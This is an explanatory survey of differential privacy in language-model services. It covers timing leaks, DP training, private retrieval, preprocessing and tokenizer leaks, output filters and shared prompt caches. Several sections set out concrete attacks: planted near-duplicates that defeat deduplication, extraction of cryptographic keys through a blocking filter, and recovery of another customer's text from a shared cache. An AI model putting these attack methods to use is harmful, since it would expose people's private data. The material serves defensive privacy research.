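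MammothDP also addresses the risk that an operator restarts the machine to collect more timings. An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its record of the spent budget after each calculation, so an operator could start a query, time it, shut the machine down before the update and try again. MammothDP commits to each calculation before starting it. If the machine crashes, it can repeat only the same calculation with the same random numbers, which should produce the same timing.

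The proof assumes a word-RAM, an idealised computer in which every basic instruction takes one step. The developers extended it so that drawing Gaussian noise and computing a logarithm or an exponential also take one step each, and argued that constant-time software makes this reasonable in practice. They then checked the compiled program with Microwalk, a tool that looks for data-dependent behaviour, and found none on 100 random inputs for each component. This is good evidence about the code, but the test does not measure how long the processor takes.

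### Real machines

On real processors, the same instruction can take different amounts of time. *MammothDP* cites a processor on which multiplying ordinary numbers takes 4 clock cycles but multiplying numbers extremely close to zero can take more than 200. *MammothDP*'s arithmetic library avoids that problem. Ratliff and Vadhan added timing privacy to the OpenDP software library as a demonstration, and say that it does not protect against someone measuring physical time. They expect the framework to carry over to carefully controlled machines, since it needs only an upper bound on how much one record can change the running time, but a bound that always holds is difficult to find.

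Slightly underestimating the timing difference does little harm. If the hospital sets its delay for a difference of 1 millisecond and the real difference is 2, the timing ε rises from 0.5 to 1. But a large underestimate destroys the guarantee. Programs in languages such as Java occasionally pause to reclaim unused memory (garbage collection), and a single record can trigger the pause. Suppose the pause lasts 50 milliseconds. With the hospital's delay, more than 99.999% of replies without that record arrive less than 50 milliseconds after the normal running time, and no reply with it does.

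Memory caches can change a query's running time even when the data are identical. The definition has to hold whatever state the machine starts in, so if a query takes 5 milliseconds when its data are already in the cache and 40 when they are not, the bound must be at least 35 milliseconds. The hospital would then need an average delay of about a second. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, handle records in batches. One more record may add almost no time if it fits into a batch that is already running, or the time of a whole batch if it starts a new one.

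Other users of a shared machine can also make the bound wrong. If their work slows the hospital's query tenfold, a 1-millisecond difference becomes 10 milliseconds and the timing ε rises from 0.5 to 5. An attacker who rents space on the machine could cause that slowdown deliberately. The attacker might also see the processor go idle when the calculation ends and the delay begins, which would make the delay useless.

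In *Hermetic*, Xu, Papadimitriou and colleagues tried to make the hardware behave more like the idealised machine. Hermetic runs small operations, such as sorting a block of data, on a processor core that nothing else can interrupt, with a reserved part of the cache that it loads beforehand and clears afterwards. It then pads each operation to about twice its usual running time. To avoid padding larger queries to the worst case, it adds random numbers of dummy rows, using the same shifted Laplace noise as above.

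No operation exceeded the time limit in Hermetic's experiments, but the limit comes from measurements of each processor model, which cannot prove that a slower run will never happen. Hermetic also needs its own hypervisor, a software layer beneath the operating system, because the trusted hardware of the time let the operating system interrupt protected programs. Someone with physical access could still measure the processor's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

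## What does differential privacy cover in a deployed language model?

A language-model service holds at least four kinds of private data: the model's training text, documents or worked examples the operator supplies with a question, usage statistics, and whatever each user types. Differentially private mechanisms exist for all four, but they protect different people from different observers.

| Data | Where the noise goes | Usual privacy unit | Who learns little, and about what |
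|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Into training, or into each answer | One stretch of text | Anyone who uses the model, about one stretch |
| Retrieved documents and examples | Into the writing of the answer | One document or example | The user who reads the answer, about one document |
| Usage statistics | Into the published totals | One user or one conversation | Whoever reads the totals, about one user or conversation |
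| The user's own prompt | Into the words, before they leave the user's device | One word | The provider, about each original word |

When a developer calls a model differentially private, the guarantee normally covers only the training text.

### Training with noise

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. The gradient for one example is the list of small changes to the weights that would most improve the prediction. DP-SGD limits how much any example can affect the weights. Each update has four steps:

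1. Choose a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute each example's gradient g separately, and shrink it if it is longer than a fixed limit C, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
3. Add up the results, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and adjust the weights accordingly.

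This works like the hospital's noisy count. Removing one example changes the total by at most C, and the noise is proportional to C. An accounting program then computes a single ε and δ for all the updates.

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open model trained entirely with DP, at one billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training text held 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Batches averaged 517,989 sequences, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch. Over 100,000 updates, each sequence was used about four times on average.

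The noise multiplier σ was 0.61, so when a sequence entered an update, the noise could be smaller than the sequence's contribution. Much of the protection therefore comes from the attacker not knowing which updates used the sequence. The guarantee would be much weaker against someone inside the data centre who could see the batches. The proof also does not cover the length of the training run. *MammothDP* describes an attack on decision trees in which that length revealed single records.

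The privacy unit is a sequence, not a person or a document. The developers packed text into sequences of fixed length, so a long document fills several. They also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the standard rule for groups of records guarantees only ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

VaultGemma is also less accurate than ordinary models. It answered 11.2% of the general-knowledge questions in the TriviaQA test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and 6.0% for GPT-2, from 2019. But when its developers prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model they tested did so at a detectable rate.

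Many developers apply DP only to fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and then wrote articles on the same topics. In its articles about AI, 32.9% of claims were correct before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.7% without DP and 33.8% at ε = 16, but at ε = 8 accuracy was 31.6%, so the model showed no measurable gain from the training articles.

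Attacks on DP fine-tuned models have mostly failed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained at ε = 3, 5 and 8 never reproduced planted secrets, even those that appeared 50 times. An attack meant to distinguish training texts from other texts did no better than chance. The results were almost the same at all three settings, so these tests cannot show how much extra protection a smaller ε provides.

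### Why serving adds nothing about the training text

The trained weights W are the output of a DP mechanism, so the post-processing rule covers anything computed from them without going back to the training text. Everything an observer of the service sees, including answers, delays, message sizes and cache hits, is some function f(W, p, r), where p is the users' prompts and r is the random choices and machine state.

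For fixed p and r, any set S of possible views corresponds to the set of weights W for which f(W, p, r) falls in S. The DP guarantee limits how much one training sequence can change the probability of that set of weights. Averaging over r leaves the limit unchanged, so the observer's whole view has the same ε and δ as the weights.

Anyone can download VaultGemma and inspect its weights, so its privacy guarantee has to hold against attackers who know far more than a customer who can only time its replies. Timing even a million replies cannot reveal more about a training sequence than the guarantee already allows. The operator therefore doesn't need to pad replies or add random delays to protect the training text.

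The argument fails if the service uses the training text again. Suppose the hospital trains a chatbot on patients' letters with DP-SGD and then lets it search the same letters to answer questions. The guarantee for the weights still holds, but the answers and response times depend directly on the letters. A filter that blocks answers resembling the training text creates the same problem.

### Adding noise to the answers instead

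An operator can also train ordinary models, keep them hidden and add noise to their answers. Dwork and Feldman proposed this approach in *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018). A simple version splits the training data into 100 parts, trains a model on each part, and releases the models' majority vote after adding noise. One record affects only one model, so it can change only one vote.

Private prediction avoids some of the drawbacks of private training, but every answer uses some of the privacy budget. Dwork and Feldman's definition, as *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) restates it, covers all the answers in an interaction. However, they focused on single predictions, which suit applications where each user asks few questions and users don't share answers.

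Some systems use less of the privacy budget when the models agree. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) points out that the reported privacy loss may then reveal private information, much as the remaining budget did in PINQ.

The post-processing argument does not apply to a service of this kind, because non-private models process every question. If Alice's record changed how quickly one of those models answers, the delay could reveal her presence in the data, and the proof about the noisy vote would not cover that leak.

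### Documents and examples supplied with the question

Operators often put private material in a model's prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation adds the most relevant documents from a collection, and in-context learning adds a few worked examples. Users may then learn about people in those documents or examples, even if the model was trained with differential privacy. Most DP methods for this setting run the model separately on each document or example and add noise when combining the results.

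*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) applies differential privacy to the examples given to a model. For each possible next token, the method adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns after seeing each example, limiting each example's contribution. It then chooses a token at random, favouring those with high totals. With eight examples and ε = 4, a model sorted news stories into four topics with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 87.5% without privacy and 65.4% with no examples. Privacy reduced accuracy more on a task that matched images with invented names, from 89.1% to 53.7% at ε = 1.

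These figures are for one answer, and each further question adds to the privacy loss. Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot (2025), in *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search*, reduce this loss by giving each record its own privacy budget and drawing only on the budgets of the records that the search selects. They also describe an alternative in which the operator uses privacy budget once to generate artificial examples privately and reuses them for any number of questions. The service then no longer needs the real examples, so the post-processing argument applies again.

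For retrieval, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, draft an answer from each of 80 documents and count the words that appear in the drafts. If the counts of the most common words are far enough above the rest, the model uses those words to write the final answer. Otherwise it answers without the documents.

On one set of questions, a small Llama model's word-overlap score rose from 21.7 without documents to 25.2 with the method at ε = 8. At ε = 1, the method was generally no better than using no documents. The experiments used δ = 10⁻⁴ with 21 million passages, which is loose enough that a system could publish about 2,100 randomly chosen passages in full and still meet the guarantee.

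The system in *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) answered 100 questions with a total ε of about 10 by giving each document its own privacy budget and, in the main experiments, letting it contribute to only one answer. Counting every question against the whole collection would have required a total ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy. The formal guarantee is weak, because an ε of 10 allows the odds of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. An attack that asked 30 tailored questions about each document did no better than chance against the private system, but it was only modestly successful against the unprotected one.

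Longer answers are harder to protect because each token reveals a little more about the private data. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduces this privacy loss by limiting only the difference that each private document makes to the model's predictions, which leaves the model's general knowledge of language intact. At ε = 10, the method's artificial hospital discharge notes scored 71 to 74 out of 100 for similarity to real ones. Notes written without any private text scored 68.6, so the private records added only a few points.

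*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) protects marked words, such as names and dates, while a model paraphrases a document. With ε between 16 and 66, the paraphrases were slightly closer to the original than paraphrases made after deleting the marked words. An attacker choosing among five candidates for the marked words was right 26% to 29% of the time, compared with about 28% after deletion and 63% with no protection. The guarantee covers only marked words, and an off-the-shelf marking tool missed 3.9% of the sensitive words.

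### Answer length, refusals and the number of documents

Whether a proof covers the length of an answer depends on how it accounts for the privacy loss from each token. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) bounds the loss per token at ε = 2Δ/T, where Δ is the most that one document can change the model's score for any token and T is the sampling temperature. The bound for an answer of L tokens is therefore 2ΔL/T. With Δ/T = 0.01, this gives ε = 4 for 200 tokens and ε = 8 for 400.

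If the output length L depends on the private documents, so does the total privacy loss, and the operator cannot state a guarantee in advance. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) fixes the maximum length to limit the total loss. *InvisibleInk* also calculates the loss from the maximum length, and it chooses the token that ends the text by the same private method as every other token, so the guarantee also covers where the answer stops. *Private PoEtry* sets the number of tokens beforehand, so the length reveals nothing about the examples.

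These proofs cover a refusal that the model writes as its answer, because it is part of the output. Tang and colleagues' system decides privately whether to fall back on an answer without documents, so revealing the fallback is also safe. The proofs would not cover a separate filter that reads the raw documents and blocks the answer. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a system that can stop an answer when its privacy budget runs out, so a user might see an unfinished answer for reasons unrelated to the question. Its private method decides which tokens spend the budget, so the stopping point is part of the output too.

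The number of documents used is more likely to leak information. Tang and colleagues always retrieve 80 documents and choose the number of released words privately. In Wu and colleagues' system, the number of documents that pass the relevance test varies with the collection. One version releases noisy counts to set the test, but neither version releases the exact number. A web page that listed the sources behind each answer would reveal documents that the noise is meant to hide.

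None of these proofs covers response time. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the answer and the public model, but their method generates 80 draft answers from the raw documents. If the drafts run in parallel, the reply has to wait for the longest one, and a single document could determine how long that takes. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests private in-context learning by planting a record half the time and asking the question most likely to reveal it. A test that checks only the answers would miss a leak through delays.

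Wu and colleagues suggest reusing past answers when documents have used up their privacy budgets. This reuse is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss for the documents, but the past answers were written in response to other people's questions. If a reused answer arrives sooner than a new one would, or repeats details that someone else typed, it can reveal that person's question.

### The user's own prompt

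No useful service can give the prompt strong DP protection against the person who reads the answer, because the answer has to depend on the prompt. Suppose a service answers each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time, and no two questions have the same correct answer. If the service were ε-private with respect to the question, it would have to respond to any one question with each of the other 999 answers at least 0.9e^(−ε) of the time. Those wrong answers can make up at most 10% of its replies to that question, so 999 × 0.9e^(−ε) ≤ 0.1, and ε must be at least 9.1. For a million questions, the minimum is 16.

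The person who typed a prompt is usually the one who reads the answer, so the prompt only needs to be kept from everyone else. That confidentiality depends on encryption, access controls and separation between customers, and lowering the ε of the training run does not improve it.

A user who distrusts the provider can randomise the prompt before sending it. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes a method that replaces each word with a random alternative, usually one with a similar meaning. Everything the provider observes afterwards depends only on the altered prompt, so by post-processing the privacy guarantee also covers delays and caches. But the number of words stays the same, the general topic often survives, and the total ε may grow with the length of the prompt. The model also answers the altered question, which may not be the one the user wanted to ask.

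Most services receive users' original words, so side channels can expose them. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes attacks that infer the content of conversations from response times, shared caches and the sizes of encrypted messages. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), an attacker using another GPU in the same server estimated the length of a victim's answers almost perfectly in some setups. For models that refuse briefly, the attacker could sometimes also detect refusals. This did not work on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden questions at full length.

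## Can steps before and after private training undo its guarantee?

The post-processing argument applies to a service built on a DP-SGD model only if nothing else in the service depends on the training data. Developers often use those data in other steps. They remove duplicates before training, build a vocabulary from the text, choose settings by trial and error, and sometimes block answers that match the training text. The usual DP-SGD proof covers none of these steps.

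*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2024) shows how attackers can exploit several of these steps. The paper calls the leaks side channels, although they do not come from timing or hardware. The attacker sends ordinary queries, reads ordinary answers, and knows roughly how the components work. Some attacks also require adding examples to the training data, which is possible when developers collect data from the web.

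### Deduplication before DP-SGD

Developers remove duplicates because models memorise repeated examples more easily, and because ten copies of a record weaken its DP guarantee about tenfold. Most tools also remove near-duplicates, which are records whose similarity to another record passes some threshold. Whether one record is kept therefore depends on which others are present. But the DP-SGD proof starts from the filtered dataset and assumes that one person's record changes only one item in it.

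Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's photo is in a training set. The deduplication software represents each image as an arrow of length 1, measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, and treats two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9. The attacker can make N altered copies that each have a similarity of 0.9 to Alice's photo but only 0.9², or 0.81, to one another. Each copy then counts as a duplicate of her photo but not of the other copies.

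If Alice's photo is absent, all N copies stay in the dataset. If it is present, the software keeps at most one of the N + 1 duplicates. If it keeps her photo, the two filtered datasets differ in N + 1 records. DP has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that an attacker has prepared, so the proof guarantees only the bound for a group of N + 1 records, (N + 1)ε.

With N = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is ε = 11, so Alice's presence could change the odds of an outcome by a factor of about 60,000. The parameter δ grows even faster, from 10⁻⁵ to about 0.35, so a system that published its entire dataset one time in three would satisfy the guarantee.

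This calculation gives an upper limit on the leak, and Debenedetti and colleagues also estimated a lower limit. They picked a random image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and added 256 near-copies of it. They deduplicated the data with a popular open-source tool at its default settings and trained 128 models with DP-SGD, with and without the original image in the collected data. They then estimated the privacy loss of the whole process by testing whether each model had learned the copies. When DP-SGD's own analysis gave ε = 1, 1.5 and 3, the estimated ε for the whole process was at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

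The larger estimates probably rest on a statistical model of the attack's errors, because counting right and wrong guesses on 128 models can demonstrate an ε of at most about 3 or 4. The flaw in the proof follows from the number of records deduplication can change, so it does not depend on these estimates.

The attack is also strong against models trained without DP. With eight near-copies per target, it detected 90.4% of the targets that were present, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The best earlier attack, on data that had not been deduplicated, detected 6.3%. The attackers gave the copies a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern so that the models would memorise them. Most copies still worked when the attackers' guess of the similarity threshold was off by 2%, so varying the threshold slightly at random is not a defence.

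Text deduplication could reveal what a training record says, as well as whether it is in the data. Suppose an attacker knows the wording of a medical form in the training data but not the diagnosis on it. The attacker plants a family of overlapping passages for each possible diagnosis. The software deletes the overlap only in the family with the right diagnosis, which joins two marker phrases that the attacker placed on either side. To identify the diagnosis, the attacker checks which joined phrase the model was most likely trained on.

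Defences against tampering can cause similar leaks. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data, a defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates look alike. An attacker who imitated a target's data could tell whether the target was taking part from the defence's effect on the attacker's own updates. The attack worked 85% of the time in a small simulation, compared with 67.5% for an attack that did not use the defence.

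Despite these attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend keeping deduplication, because the risks from repeated data are greater.

### Extending the proof to preprocessing

Preprocessing, like the data transformations that PSI allows, is harmless if it treats each record separately under a fixed rule, such as deleting any document that contains a phone number. Lau and Passerat-Palmbach (2021), in *Statistical Privacy Guarantees of Machine Learning Preprocessing Techniques*, point out that developers often choose the rule after looking at the data, which can leak information.

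Deduplication could also run separately on each user's records. If the privacy unit is a user, the dependence between records then stays within one user's data. Copies held by different users would remain in the training set.

Other preprocessing needs the whole dataset. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) leaves such steps unchanged and accounts for their effect in the privacy proof. The resulting bound depends on how many other records one person's data can alter, and by how much. Suppose a survey has 1,000 records, 100 of which lack a value that the software fills in with the average. Changing one person's answer also shifts all 100 filled-in values, so 101 records change and the rule for groups of records gives a total of 101ε. But each filled-in value moves very little. For a statistic that changes gradually with the data and has Laplace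 noise added, the paper's bound is ε(1 + 2 × 100/900), or about 1.22ε.

This method does not help against the planted copies, because deduplication removes records outright instead of shifting them slightly. The bound is ε(1 + p), where p is the number of records that one record can affect, so ten copies again give 11ε. Hu and colleagues regard such datasets as pathological and rarely of practical interest, which is reasonable for data that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can create one deliberately.

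One remedy is to test the data privately before releasing anything. This has been worked out for principal component analysis, which compresses data to its main patterns of variation. The system measures how many records would have to change before the data became pathological, adds noise to that number, and refuses to continue if the result is too small. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it needs a margin of about 12 records. The test adds another ε to the total privacy loss, and anyone who can tamper with the data might be able to trigger a refusal.

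The developer could instead make the preprocessing private, or base it on public data. Hu and colleagues warn that private preprocessing can need more data than private training does, and that good public data may not exist.

A private step also uses some of the privacy budget, but better accounting can reduce the amount. Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) track the privacy losses from preprocessing, generation and DP-SGD together in *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. Earlier methods lost precision because they had to translate the separate proofs into a common form, so the new method needs less noise for the same total guarantee.

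### Private data that only guide the work

Software that generates artificial tables often begins by reading the smallest and largest value in each column of the real table. One very rich person can set the top of the income column, so the range the generator uses reveals that person's income. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) describes taking ranges from the real data as common practice in DP software libraries. In *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), when the software did this, an attack on generators trained at ε = 1 was almost perfect for every generator tested.

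The developer can estimate the ranges privately. In that experiment, the researchers set aside ε = 1 for dividing columns into intervals and used half of it to find the ranges, which left less for choosing the intervals.

Private data can leak even from a model that never trains on them. A hospital might use its own scans only to select similar public images, then train a model on those. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) attacked this kind of selection using a public pool of 12.8 million images. One selection method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image, so a single private image can decide whether a public one is chosen.

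An attacker can add oddly captioned public images that the method will select only if a particular private image is present. If they are selected, their captions leave a detectable trace in the trained model. With 100 private satellite images, the attack detected up to 21.4% of those used, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The researchers confirmed once that models learn the captions, then checked only whether the method selected the planted images, because training a model for every test would have taken too much computation.

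Adding noise to the selection worked well against a stronger attack that has access to the scores themselves. Detection fell from 98.4% to 5.4% at ε = 100, and to 1.1% at ε = 10, which is close to chance. A guarantee of ε = 100 provides almost no formal protection, so the result at that level shows only that this attack failed. The paper leaves the effect on the model's accuracy for later work.

### Choosing the settings

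Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as the size of each update. Developers often try many values without privacy, then run DP-SGD once with the best one. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the chosen value can leak information. In an example built to make this point, they trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points, then added eight outliers. With the outliers, accuracy was highest when one setting was about 8. Without them, raising that setting only made the classifier worse, so anyone who learned the chosen value could infer the outliers' presence. They describe hyperparameters as a narrow channel.

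The developer can make every trial run private, but the ε values add up under composition, so ten runs at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1. Papernot and Steinke proved that the total can be much smaller if the developer draws the number of runs at random, picks a random setting for each run, and releases only the best result. With a suitable distribution for the number of runs, and δ = 0, the total is twice the ε of a single run, or 0.2 in this example, however many runs take place.

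The drawback is that the number of training runs is unpredictable. If the average is ten, there is about a 27% chance of getting only one. Every run also has to use DP training, which takes more computing than ordinary training.

*Revisiting Hyperparameter Tuning with Differential Privacy* (2022) proposes a tuning method that does not require private trial runs and whose extra privacy loss does not depend on the number of settings. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), the general bounds on privacy loss from tuning are tight for some algorithms but not for DP-SGD, so tuning DP-SGD may leak less than they allow.

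*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) tunes a small model and calculates the matching update sizes for a large one. This saves computation, but if the small model trains on private data, its privacy loss still counts towards the total.

Tuning can also weaken privacy without changing ε. Developers who tune for accuracy at a fixed ε tend to choose larger batches, larger updates and longer training. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that these choices increase measured leakage. The formal guarantee is only an upper limit on leakage, and a tuned model may come closer to that limit.

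### Vocabularies built from the training text

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is rare elsewhere may enter the vocabulary only because one source used it heavily. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp".

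Many companies publish their tokenizers' vocabularies so that customers can check bills based on token counts. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) used vocabularies to infer which websites had supplied the training text. On a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best attack had a 77.1% chance of ranking a website that was used above one that was not, compared with 50% for random guessing.

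*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised this to 87.5% by concentrating on rare tokens. Larger vocabularies leaked more, and the same attack scored only 75.0% with 80,000 tokens. These tests concern whole websites, and one person's text would usually have much less influence. But a single record can still add a token if a string is just below the cut-off, so a vocabulary built this way has no DP guarantee.

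Keeping the vocabulary secret does not fully solve the problem. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so Debenedetti and colleagues stated a fact, repeated a test string many times, and then asked about the fact. The model could answer if the string was a single token, but if it was two, the repetitions pushed the fact past the limit. Recovering GPT-2's whole vocabulary took about 820 million queries, but working out how the model split a particular text took about 30,000 queries per megabyte.

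Removing rare tokens reduces the leak, but the model then needs more tokens for the same text. Jain and colleagues' attack still scored about 59% after a defence removed roughly 115,000 tokens. They did not test vocabularies built with DP. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the usual private algorithms for finding common words across many devices need a large privacy budget of their own.

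*VaultGemma* uses the same non-private vocabulary as Google's Gemini models, so its guarantee does not cover anything the vocabulary reveals. The proof also covers only the steps after the developers packed documents into sequences. If the packing software works through documents in order, removing one document could shift the boundaries of many later sequences, so the guarantee for sequences does not directly translate into one for documents.

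A differentially private vocabulary would still reveal general facts about the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the order of the merges in GPT-4o's tokenizer to estimate that 39% of the tokenizer's training text was not in English.

### Filters that block training text

Some services check each answer against the training data and block passages that match. This prevents the model from reciting private text, but it also means that any passage the service produces was not in the training data. An attacker can therefore test whether a passage was in the data by trying to make the service produce it.

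The model might also fail to complete a passage because it assigns it a low probability. To rule this out, Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the passage many times in the prompt, which makes a capable model almost certain to continue it. If the service still did not complete the passage, the filter had probably blocked it.

Researchers tested whether they could use a filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to learn when GitHub had last collected its training data. The filter can block code that resembles that data. Using changes to a popular open-source project, they found that Copilot would reproduce all the code added after October 2021, and inferred that GitHub had last collected training data around then. OpenAI's models of that period had the same cut-off date. The filter's exact design was secret, and the attack wrongly classified some older code.

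In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, that blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data. They then added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter. Starting from the standard header of a key file, the attack tried possible next tokens, kept any that the filter blocked, and backtracked at dead ends. It recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries or more per key. Because the models were never trained on the keys, the leak came entirely from the filter.

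DP-SGD cannot prevent this attack, because a single training record decides whether the filter blocks a passage. As with Alice's slow query, the only guarantee for the combined system has δ close to 1. Removing the filter closes the leak, and a DP-trained model may have little need for it, except where the same text appears in many sequences. A filter based on a public list of forbidden text would also be safe, though it could not recognise private passages.

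### Filters that compare users' queries

Some filters store users' queries instead of training data. A person trying to fool an image classifier may send many slight variations of one picture until the classifier misclassifies one. One defence stores a fingerprint of every picture that any user sends and rejects new pictures that closely resemble earlier ones.

An attacker can send a picture and, if it is rejected, learn that somebody has probably sent it before. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with 1,000 pictures that simulated users had sent and 1,000 that they had not sent, and classified all 2,000 correctly. As with prompts, DP training does not protect these pictures. Tools that detect AI-written text by storing a model's past answers have the same weakness, since anyone can check whether the model gave someone else a particular answer.

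If the provider compares each user's queries only with that user's own earlier ones, nobody can learn about other people's queries from a rejection. But an attacker can open many accounts and send a few pictures from each, which the shared record was meant to prevent. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a picture only after a random number of similar ones, but they did not test this. One person's query would change the count by only one, so a carefully chosen random threshold might satisfy DP. The provider would have to limit how often anyone could repeat the test, and would let through more of a real attack before stopping it.

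## What do shared prompt caches reveal, and can the leak be closed?

Like filters that store users' queries, a shared prefix cache can reveal one customer's input to another. The cache stores much more of users' text than the filters do, and most language-model services keep one because it saves a great deal of computation. Providers have mostly responded by giving each account its own cache. Whether accounts could safely share one depends on how much of a server's work its customers can observe.

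### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. During prefill it calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same first 2,000 tokens produce the same keys and values for those tokens. Prefix caching stores the keys and values of recent prompts and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way.

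vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a code calculated from the block's own tokens and the label of the previous block. A new prompt can therefore reuse stored blocks only up to the first difference, and the server has to compute everything after that point.

Caching saves a lot of time on long prompts. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a model with seven billion weights on a data-centre GPU. When the server had already processed the first 2,119 tokens of the prompt (a cache hit), the first token of the answer took 32.8 milliseconds. When it had not (a miss), the first token took 149.6 milliseconds. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 38.7 and 104.1 milliseconds. This difference is smaller, so shorter matches are harder to detect.

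Many providers also charge less for cached tokens and report their number with each answer, so a customer may not need to time anything.

If accounts share a cache, a hit shows that someone sent the same text within the provider's retention period, typically five minutes to a day. This can confirm that a company is using a confidential set of instructions, or that somebody has submitted a particular document, though it does not show who sent the text.

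Prompts built from templates are especially exposed. Addagada's example is a request to show the transactions for a given account number and month. Someone who knows the template can check with a single request whether a particular account number is in the cache.

### Which services shared their caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical tests on response times to look for prompt caching at 17 commercial providers. It detected caching at eight, and seven of those, including OpenAI, shared caches across all users.

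Gu and colleagues also found evidence in the timings that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, is a decoder-only Transformer. OpenAI had not published this detail. In a decoder-only Transformer, each token's calculations depend only on earlier tokens, as prefix caching requires.

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers restricted sharing to a single account after the audit. What counts as an account varies. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, but only by organisation when customers use its models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Co-workers whose requests go through the same organisation or workspace may therefore still share a cache.

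### Relays that merge customers into one account

Many people use models through a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to several providers. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports 10 million users. A relay gives each customer a separate login, but it often sends all their requests to the provider under its own account. The provider then puts those requests in one cache, so separating caches by account doesn't separate the relay's customers from each other.

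*CacheProbe* (2026) reports that OpenRouter accounts shared a cache by default at all three providers tested. The sharing disappeared when customers sent requests directly to the provider or supplied their own provider keys.

Sun and colleagues traced the cause in five open-source programs for running relays, none of which gave each customer a separate provider account by default. In their basic test, one customer sent a long random text, a second customer sent the same text, the first customer repeated it, and the second sent an unrelated text. With OpenAI models, every program reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 cached tokens for the four requests. The second customer had read from the first customer's cache, and the zero for the unrelated text shows that the system was not reporting hits for everything. The pattern was the same for all five programs with Anthropic models.

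The researchers chose 28 popular OpenRouter models by traffic before testing any of them. They found prompt cache sharing between accounts for 12, which together carried 33.7% of the traffic to the eligible models. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested, the results for 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four. The problem recurs on busy models, but these figures don't measure how many requests it affects.

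They also showed that a relay's cache can reveal unknown text, though only in a controlled test. One of their own accounts sent a secret of eight words, each drawn from four known candidates, and another account recovered all eight. This took 258 requests, including checks that the attacker's own requests had not caused the hits. With 2,048 candidates per word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. The attack also relied on a route that counted cached tokens individually, whereas some others count them in blocks of 128.

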